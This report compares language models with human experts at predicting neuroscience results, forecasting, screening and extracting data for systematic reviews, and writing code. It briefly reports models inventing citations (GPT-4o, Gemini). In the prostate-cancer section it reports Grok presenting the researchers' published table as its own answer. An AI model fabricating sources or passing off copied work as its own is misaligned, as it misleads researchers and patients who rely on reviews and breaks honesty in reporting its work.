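*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 2023 abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each of 200 test items, neuroscientists changed the results in an abstract, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, and left the background and methods alone. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

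The human baseline came from 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, with ten years of research experience on average. Each judged about nine abstracts online, without looking anything up, and rated their confidence.

The researchers did not put a question to the models. They calculated how predictable each model found each version, using a measure called perplexity:

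perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

If a model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities counted as its confidence.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and some were small even for that time.

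The models might have seen the real abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for texts that were far more predictable to a model than to an ordinary file-compression program. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any model's training data, showed this sign, but the abstracts did not. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained small models from scratch on older neuroscience papers, without the test items. The largest of these models scored 72%, still well above the neuroscientists.

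Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences may hint at the finding. When the researchers showed the models only the sentences with altered results, accuracy fell a lot, so the models had been using the rest of the abstract, which may have included such hints. The neuroscientists could use the same hints, so the comparison is still fair. But a scientist planning an experiment has no finished abstract, so 81% probably overstates how well these models would have predicted her result.

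*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on neuroscience text in reverse order also excelled at the test, so what the models learned does not seem to depend on reading as people do.

### Combining two answers by confidence

In the trials with doctors, people saw the model's answer and could overrule it freely, and they rarely did better than the model alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried something else with the BrainBench data. The person and the model answer separately, and a formula called a logistic regression turns the two answers into one probability that the first version is real:

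p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M))

Here x_H is the neuroscientist's confidence, with a plus sign if she chose the first version and a minus sign if she chose the second. The sign of x_M shows the model's choice in the same way, and its size is the gap in perplexity between the two versions. The researchers estimate the weights β_H and β_M from other items, and a teammate whose confident answers tend to be right gets a larger weight. β₀ corrects for any general lean towards the first or second version and can be zero here. The expression in the brackets is a log odds, so the formula combines the two opinions by adding them.

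For example, the model might favour the first version of an item with a perplexity gap of 0.3, while the neuroscientist favours the second with a confidence of 84 out of 100. With invented weights of 3 for the model and 0.018 for her, the model contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which by itself would mean a 71% probability for the first version. She contributes 0.018 × (−84) = −1.51. The sum is −0.61, so p is 35%, and the combined answer is the second version. If her confidence had been only 30, she would have contributed −0.54. The sum would then be 0.36 and p 59%, so the combined answer would be the first version.

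Her weight is invented, but it fits the real neuroscientists' results. In the 2024 preprint, Yáñez and colleagues report that the neuroscientists were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high. With a weight of 0.018, a confidence of 30 corresponds to a 63% chance of being right, and a confidence of 84 to an 82% chance.

A person who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve the combined score. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 items right and a neuroscientist gets 70. On 15 of the items, the model is unsure and she is sure. The model gets 8 of those right and she gets 12. A rule that follows her on those 15 items and the model on the other 85 gets 84 right. This works only if her confidence tracks her accuracy, because otherwise the rule could not identify the items on which she does better. Her errors also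 have to differ from the model's, because following her would change nothing if she missed the same seven items.

Both conditions held on BrainBench. People and models were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues also found that items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for other models (an average correlation of 0.75), but that difficulty for models correlated only weakly with difficulty for people (0.15).

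Yáñez and colleagues tested every possible team of one neuroscientist and three versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Adding the human improved every team of models, a synergy that the trials with doctors never found. A model also gained more from a human partner than from a second model. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding a human no longer helped reliably. The formula probably succeeds where the doctors failed because it weights each team member's opinion by that member's record on other items, whereas doctors can be stubborn or deferential.

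### When the model is much better than the person

The researchers chose these conditions partly because the gap between people and models was small. They used 100 items written by GPT-4, on which people did better than on the others, and did not use the strongest models available. They acknowledge that a human could add nothing to a far superior model, since a model that made no mistakes would not need human help.

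A highly confident neuroscientist is right 81.9% of the time. If her errors are independent of the model's, her answer should override the model's only where the model gives its choice a probability below about 82%. A better model would have fewer such items, and there would eventually be too few to justify paying for her time.

The expert's opinion can still be useful when it doesn't change which result is likelier. If the model gives a result a 90% probability, the combined probability is about 98% if she confidently agrees and about 67% if she confidently disagrees. Somebody deciding whether to spend a year on an experiment may act differently at 98% than at 67%. This benefit would also shrink if newer models made more of the same errors as people, and nobody seems to have run this test with the models of 2026.

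The formula also needs a reliable measure of confidence, and a newer test found that the confidence models state in words is not reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) took 405 prediction tasks from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, but most ask for a written prediction or a number within an accepted range, so scores are much lower than on BrainBench. Without web access, the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts in their own subfields scored about 20%.

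The experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. (They scored 20% overall, so the second group can't have been more than about a fifth of the questions.) The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated a question as predictable.

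This result seems to contradict BrainBench, which may be because the two tests measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the model for a rating from one to five. Luo and colleagues had warned that asking in words might give less reliable answers. This matters in practice because companies often don't give users access to the probabilities. The tasks were also harder than BrainBench's, which could be part of the explanation.

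Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts had rated as more predictable. A laboratory could therefore ask a scientist which questions are predictable and take the model's answer only on those. In the photograph experiment in the last section, people were bad at choosing what to hand over to a model, but they had to judge whether they would get a photograph right themselves, while the scientists were judging how predictable a question was.

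### How to score a forecast

A forecast about the world is usually a probability, so it is rarely simply right or wrong. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the final score is the average over all questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

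If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse. The second term is the same for everybody. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. A score of 0.10 may therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so raw scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

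Luck greatly affects forecasting scores when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

### ForecastBench

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, are the toughest human baseline in this field. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

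The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with these people on ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions. Software writes the "dataset" questions from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The "market" questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites. They often concern one-off events with no series of past data. Each type makes up half of the overall score.

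Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%. In the first ForecastBench results, from 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best models 0.122. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd. Superforecasters still led the best model, 0.081 to 0.101, on a version of the score adjusted for question difficulty.

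In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably about as accurate as superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers more impressive than beating them on dataset questions, where looking up data helps more. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

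Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the human data in this comparison are limited. The superforecasters gave their predictions once, in mid-2024, on questions that today's systems have never answered. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's scoring code, half of their overall score comes from 57 market questions. The institute uses the difficulty adjustment to compare forecasts made two years apart, warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

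Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, makes further objections. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it points out that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in a short time. Developers now also know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. That is a good reason to distrust a single winner. It is less convincing against 17 entries, although their luck is partly shared because they answer overlapping questions and three come from the same company.

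The adjustment could also be unfair to the models. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how wrong the market price was. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes prediction markets as inundated with AI. If AI has made prices more accurate since 2024, earning the same adjusted score now takes better forecasting than it did then.

### Borrowed answers

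ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the outcomes. But a model can use people's forecasts. *Foresight Arena* reports that the best models in 2024 scored 0.122 when they saw the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they didn't.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading systems with a simple rule that used no language model. The rule repeated the crowd's estimate on market questions and used a historical rate on dataset questions. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, only the paper's own system beat the rule by a significant margin. The other systems included GPT-5 and an earlier Cassi system.

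Their system scored 71.0 on the adjusted Brier Index, compared with 70.9 for the median superforecaster. Epoch AI explains that on this scale, 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. The questions in this experiment already had answers, so the test is only fair if the search tool hides everything written after the forecast date. Even one later article can give the outcome away. Forecasts made in advance, like those on the public leaderboard, are more reliable evidence.

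When a betting market already covers a question, someone who only wants a good forecast has little reason to care whether the model worked it out or took it from the market. The model's ability to forecast by itself matters for questions nobody has bet on, which include most questions a company or hospital has about its own plans.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other systems came second and fifth, and people took third and fourth place. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A forecast earned more points the closer it was to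 the truth and the longer it had been close.

Jeffrey Liang won, having spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system by his own estimate. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The expensive additions may matter less than the underlying language models, which anybody can rent, or he may have been lucky, or both. His system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems only, which suggests that his win wasn't only luck.

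The human crowd consisted of people who chose to enter, and Hindustan Times notes that they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also employs selected professionals, called Pro Forecasters, as a tougher baseline. When Metaculus (2026) launched its own AI benchmark in February, these professionals were still ahead of AI, and the site projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Winning the cup doesn't show that AI has already overtaken them.

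*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. A person who came third may have had a model's help, so the cup doesn't compare unaided people with models.

It also covers only about four months. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead. Nobody can check this yet, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

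### From a forecast to a decision

Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. For most decisions, nobody would pay for superforecasters, so the realistic baseline is a guess by the person in charge, which even a mediocre system might improve on.

That person still has to choose the question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end the common cold would succeed. Success could mean many things, so he asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it estimated 7%. It also suggested asking about a 25% reduction, which might well have produced a very different estimate. Mantic's founder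 told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. That would help people who don't know what to ask, but a donor would still have to decide what result would make the project worthwhile.

Even a well-chosen question may not be the one the decision depends on. The donor needs two forecasts, one with the project and one without it. According to the system's explanation, the project had a budget of less than $500 million. If $500 million raised the chance of halving colds from zero to 7%, it would be well spent as long as halving them was worth more than about $7 billion. But if there was a 5% chance that other people's research would halve colds anyway, the money would add only two percentage points, and halving colds would have to be worth more than $25 billion.

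These "what if" forecasts are harder to make and check because only one of the two futures happens. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. A conditional forecast can mislead even when it is accurate. For example, stock markets might do badly after one party wins elections only because voters turn to that party when the economy is already weak. An accurate forecast of that pattern would not tell a voter what her choice would cause.

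The user of a forecast still has to judge whether the probability is high enough to act on. A 10% chance that a port will close may be enough for a hospital to stock up on a vital drug, while a toy shop may not need to do anything.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let four models choose bets as well as make forecasts. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the models searched for news, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and each placed a virtual $100 bet. All four named the same most likely result in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Much of that spread could be luck, since one winning long shot can change the total return on a hundred bets. But models that agree on the favourite can also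 choose different bets, with one backing the favourite for a small, likely gain and another backing an outsider at long odds.

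## Searching and summarising the scientific literature

The last section was about predicting unseen results. Doctors and officials more often need to know what published studies have found, and there are usually too many studies for one person to read. In medicine, the standard tool is the systematic review, which tries to collect every study on a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines the results using a method the reviewers chose in advance. The best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international network of researchers. Treatment guidelines rely on such reviews, so a mistake in one can affect many patients.

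### The steps of a systematic review

| Step | What the reviewers do | How well specified |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Query databases for records that might be relevant | Partly: nobody knows how many relevant studies exist |
| Screening | Discard irrelevant records, first by title and abstract, then by full text | Well, if the inclusion criteria are clear |
| Data extraction | Copy out facts such as the number of patients and deaths | Well |
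| Risk-of-bias rating | Use a checklist to judge how much each study's flaws could distort its result | Partly: experts often disagree |
| Synthesis | Combine the results, often in a weighted average called a meta-analysis | The arithmetic well, the choice of which studies to combine poorly |
| Writing | Explain the findings and how certain they are | Poorly |

Two people usually screen papers and extract data independently, then settle their disagreements. Screening alone takes about 30% to 40% of the total time, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*.

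### How OpenScholar answers a research question

Someone who doesn't need every study can ask a model a question, but the model may make up its sources. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, had GPT-4o answer research questions without a search tool and list papers supporting each answer. Of the papers it listed, 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. A model working from memory can write a plausible title as easily as any other plausible sentence. Many current chatbots search the web, so they probably make up a much smaller share of their sources.

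OpenScholar avoids the problem by finding the papers first and writing afterwards:

1. The system holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. It represents each passage as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the 100 closest passages. A keyword search and a web search add more.
2. A second model reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. Frequently cited papers get a bonus, and no paper may supply more than three passages. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go to the next step.
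3. A language model writes a draft and links each citation to one of the passages.
4. The same model suggests up to three improvements, such as covering a type of experiment that the draft left out. It searches again if necessary and revises the draft.
5. Finally, it looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds a citation from the passages.

In the test for made-up papers, OpenScholar cited none. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Asai and colleagues measured support with a score out of 100, which combines the share of claims that had adequate support with the share of citations that provided it. On computer science questions, a version of OpenScholar built on GPT-4o scored 40 and one built on a much smaller model scored 48. The score is somewhat harsh, because it ignores support from a citation in a neighbouring sentence. Asai and colleagues describe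 OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with human experts. If that is right, the experts' citations must also score well below 100.

Removing the self-criticism step lowered the GPT-4o version's citation score from 40 to 31 but slightly raised the small version's. Removing the second model, which ranks the passages, lowered the GPT-4o version's score more, to 23.

The researchers also compared OpenScholar with people. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields, using ordinary search engines but no language models. Each answer took 56 minutes on average. Sixteen experts, including the 12 writers, then compared these answers with the models' answers, though nobody judged answers to a question they had answered.

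| System | Model's answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The answers in the last row were 2.4 times as long as the experts', but length doesn't explain their success. When the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to about the length of a human answer, the experts still rated 75% of the shortened answers at least as good as the human ones.

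A bigger concern is that the judges spent about five minutes on each comparison. That is enough time to see which answer covers more of the topic, but not to open the cited papers and check them. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a main reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned the citations. So the 70% is better evidence that scientists find the answers useful than that the answers are accurate.

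*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in February 2026. *Now in Nature*, from Ai2, which helped build OpenScholar, reports that the project has since led to newer research assistants, Asta and DR Tulu. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) notes that the researchers do not think such systems can fully automate literature synthesis. An answer built from ten passages can serve as an overview, but not as a systematic review, which needs every relevant study.

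### Screening and extraction with otto-SR

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR, a system that covers the review process from search to analysis. They compared it with researchers with graduate-level training who followed the usual two-person procedure. Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones discarded. The sample sizes come from a conference abstract by Cao and colleagues.

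| Measure | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The human reviewers missed nearly one relevant study in five, even working in pairs. The otto-SR system missed one in thirty and was only slightly worse than they were at discarding irrelevant records.

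The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal. The system went through 146,276 records in two days, which Cao and colleagues estimate would take one person 12 years. In a revised version of the preprint, they report that it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded very few. Because the team was also updating the reviews, some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original reviews were finished. Two people checked the system's output for the meta-analyses, so the two days may not include all the work.

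With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Additional studies can change a conclusion even when they agree with the old ones. Suppose that several equally large trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average, and that each has a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, of 2.5. Combining n of them gives a 95% confidence interval of

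2 ± 1.96 × 2.5/√n

With five of the nine trials, the interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the drug might do nothing. With all nine, it runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes zero, so a review that missed the other four would wrongly leave open whether the drug has an effect.

Otto-SR's agreement scores for assessing risk of bias were 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. The measure, Gwet's AC2, gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical and tends to be high when most studies get the same rating, so these scores may overstate the system's performance.

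The developers tested their own system and, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, have not released it to the public, so the results are hard for others to repeat. But studies with ordinary models also found high sensitivity in screening. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a set-up that kept every study reviewers eventually included and saved about 80% of the screening work. The paper also found that models still struggled to extract data when studies were complex or reported their data in unusual formats.

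### A study in which people did better

Sollini, Pini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*. They had recently published a systematic review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer, and they asked six chatbots to redo it. They ran the test in February 2025 and again in April, after several companies had updated their models.

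The published review included 18 studies. In April, Gemini found 13 of them and ChatGPT found 9, and neither added any wrong papers. To test data extraction, the researchers gave the chatbots all 18 papers and asked them to fill in a table with 198 entries. DeepSeek got 93% right and ChatGPT 50%. A customised version of ChatGPT agreed with the researchers on 56% of the risk-of-bias ratings, not much more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). No chatbot wrote a satisfactory article, even when given the researchers' tables and figures. Most drafts were very short, and many left out parts that the reporting rules for systematic reviews require.

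The people had spent about 50 hours on search and screening, 4 on extraction and 30 on writing. The chatbots took between five minutes and two hours for each step.

### Why the two studies disagree

The largest reason is the choice of reference standard. Sollini and colleagues marked the chatbots against their own published review, so the human score was 100% by definition. Any mistake in the review would have counted against a chatbot that got the answer right. DeepSeek's extraction score of 93.4% is almost identical to otto-SR's 93.1%. The two figures come from different data and marking rules, but the main difference is the human score each was compared with, which was 79.7% for otto-SR and 100% for DeepSeek.

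The tasks differed too. otto-SR's screening score measures how well it sorted records already collected. Sollini and colleagues also asked chatbots to find the papers, and some had no good way to search. Claude replied that it had no access to PubMed, the main medical database, and did not attempt the task. In the extraction task, Grok found the published review online and presented the researchers' own table as its answer, so they could not score it.

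Model age also mattered, although its effect is hard to separate from that of access to search tools. In February, Gemini found none of the 18 studies and made up 30 papers. In April, a newer version found 13 and made up none, but the researchers had also switched to a mode designed for long web searches. All of these models are now well over a year old, and so is GPT-4.1, which UBC Wiki lists among otto-SR's components.

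Sollini and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts because most research teams lack the expertise to write better ones. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the scores. Their study is a fair test of what such a team would get from a chatbot in early 2025, but a poor guide to what a purpose-built system can do.

Their doubts are most convincing for risk-of-bias rating and writing, which are less well specified than screening or extraction. The otto-SR results also don't include a test of writing.

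A third arrangement is to have people extract data with a model's help. In a user study of *SciDaSynth*, people using the tool worked faster than those without it and about as accurately. Both groups were less than 90% accurate, even though the questions were simple. Participants worked alone, without the second reader that a systematic review normally has.

### Coding news articles

Social scientists "code" texts by recording the same facts about each one, which is similar to data extraction. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, used 210 Spanish news articles about town finances. For each article, a coder listed the towns, counted them, recorded whether the article criticised the town government, and identified who made the criticism and who was its target. The last two tasks require some knowledge of Spanish politics,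 because an article may name a critic without giving the critic's party.

The researchers wrote the reference answers, with at least two people reading each article. They then compared four models from 2023 and 2024 with 146 students at a Spanish business school, who each read three articles for course credit. Every model did better than the students on every task, and the three stronger models also did better than the top half of the students. Running all four models on every article twice cost about $14.

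The students are a weak baseline for a systematic review, because its authors know the subject and have their names on the result. But students or online workers do a lot of the coding in social science, so the comparison is realistic for that work.

Bermejo and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with examples and warnings about common mistakes, but it did not systematically improve performance. Prompting may therefore matter less when a model is given the text and a short list of questions than when it has to plan a search or write an article.

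The models were also far more consistent. Two students reading the same article gave the same answer about the source of the criticism only 37% of the time, while two attempts by the models matched in 92% to 99% of cases. Consistency makes a result easier to repeat, but it can also make errors more harmful. If tired people misread figures in random directions, some of the errors cancel out in an average, but if a model always mistakes deaths after six months for deaths after a year, every error shifts the average the same way.

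### A worked example with 10,000 abstracts

Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and a pair of people and a model each screen them with the sensitivity and specificity from the otto-SR study. For every irrelevant abstract that a screener keeps, someone reads a full text needlessly. The last two rows show the results of combining the two verdicts, assuming the pair and the model make errors independently.

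| Rule | Relevant studies kept | Relevant studies missed | Needless full-text readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pair decides | 82 | 18 | 188 |
| Model decides | 97 | 3 | 208 |
| Keep if either says yes | 99 | 1 | 392 |
| Keep only if both say yes | 79 | 21 | 4 |

Most of the studies either screener keeps are false alarms, as with flags for a rare disease. The model finds 15 more relevant studies than the human pair, but it also keeps 20 more irrelevant ones that people then have to read in full. If two people each spend ten minutes on a full text, reading those 20 takes under seven hours of work.

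It is less clear whether people should screen as well. At 30 seconds per abstract, two people would need a combined 167 hours to screen all 10,000. Keeping every paper that either they or the model selected would also add 184 needless readings, which would take 61 hours. The review would gain fewer than three studies for those 228 hours, or about 85 hours per study. The true figure is probably higher, because people and the model are likely to misjudge the same vague abstracts.

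Eighty-five hours may be reasonable if the missing study could be a large trial that reverses the conclusion, but not if it would be one small trial among a hundred. Reviewers have to make that judgment, and it can affect which model they choose. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. In abstract screening, Qwen 2.5 saved the most work but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% and still saved more than 60% of the work.

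People can also read only some of the abstracts, as in the radiology section. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes LARS-GPT, a system that discards clearly irrelevant records and passes borderline ones to people. It kept more than 90% of relevant studies and cut the human workload by 40%. Another option is to use the model as an additional reader. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 screen full texts for three orthopaedic topics while two people applied the same criteria. This saves no screening work, but the people can recheck the papers on which the model disagrees with them with little extra effort.

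### Who answers for the review

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work as a whole. A model can write a draft, but it cannot be accountable, so the committee tells researchers not to list one as an author. Researchers who use AI must disclose its use and check its output. They remain responsible for the accuracy of that output, including any sources the AI gets wrong.

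Cochrane and three similar organisations (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) took the same position in a joint statement in 2025. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not undermine the quality of the review. They are responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI, and they must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment.

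How far authors can meet these duties depends on the step. Made-up references are easy to catch. The prostate cancer review cited 46 works, and looking up their titles takes less than an hour. Checking that each work supports the claim attached to it takes longer, because somebody has to read the relevant part. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a model may also attribute a real finding to the wrong study, or write a summary that reflects its training data instead of the papers it was given. Checking extracted data is also manageable. The people in Sollini and colleagues' study filled in their 198 entries in four hours, so an author could recheck every number in a review of that size in an afternoon.

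Wrongly discarded studies are much harder to find. A programmer can at least run the code that a model wrote, but nothing in a finished review shows that a study is missing. In the worked example, the model discards about 9,700 abstracts, of which three are relevant. An author who rereads a random 500 of them has only a 15% chance of finding any of the three. If the model had missed 18, the chance would still be only 61%, so finding none in the sample is only weak evidence that the model missed few.

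Testing the model on studies already known to be relevant works better. If it keeps all 50 such studies, the author can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar ones. Obscure studies may be harder to recognise than well-known ones, so this limit may not apply to them.

An author also needs to record what the model did. Bermejo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers changed between 2023 and 2025 as OpenAI updated it, and that its accuracy fell on three of the five tasks. Sollini and colleagues note that chatbots do not log their searches in a structured way unless a user asks. Without the model's version, the prompts and the original answers, nobody can later find out why a review left out a particular trial.

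Scientists have always signed papers that contain other people's work, and a senior author rarely rereads every abstract that a research assistant rejected. But the assistant can explain a decision and share the blame for a careless one. When a language model screens the abstracts, the authors alone are accountable.

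## Writing software and approving it

A mistake in a program often shows up as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a study missing from a literature review may go unnoticed for years. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results. Tests make programming one of the easiest kinds of work to grade, and language models have improved at it very quickly. But most software belongs to a project that other people have to maintain, so somebody usually has to read and approve each change too.

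### Programming contests

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students have five hours and one computer to solve a set of problems. Each problem specifies what input the program will receive, what output it must produce and how long it may run. A solution counts only if it passes all the judges' hidden tests. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11.

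These students are a strong baseline because they are among the best in the world at this kind of problem. But a contest program is about as well specified as a task can be, and nobody needs it once the judges have run it, so it can be ugly, badly explained and impossible to extend. A programmer at work usually has to change other people's code without breaking the rest of it, and the next person has to be able to understand the result.

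### Grading real fixes with tests

SWE-bench is closer to that kind of work. Its creators collected reports of bugs and missing features from open-source projects, along with the changes that resolved them. A model gets a report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and edits the code. An automatic grader runs tests from the project. The edited code must pass the tests that the human fix made pass, as well as those that already passed before it and still did afterward. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited its results to promote their models.

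A test can be too strict. Suppose a user complains that a program crashes when a file is missing, and a programmer fixes it by making the program print "File not found". If the test checks for those exact words, a model whose version prints "Cannot find the file" will fail, even though it solved the user's problem and could not have known the expected wording.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about a sixth of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Strict tests make scores too low and memorised answers make them too high, so a high score on this benchmark is hard to interpret.

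Similar faults are common in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes them to how the problems originated, in collaborations where people often discussed a change at length before accepting it. The written report may leave out what they agreed on, and the tests check for the particular change they made rather than accepting any valid solution. A task can therefore look well specified because it has a grader, even though part of the specification was never written down.

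### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

Tests can also be too lenient. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main version of the code, ask for improvements or turn it down. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes an experiment on how often maintainers would merge fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

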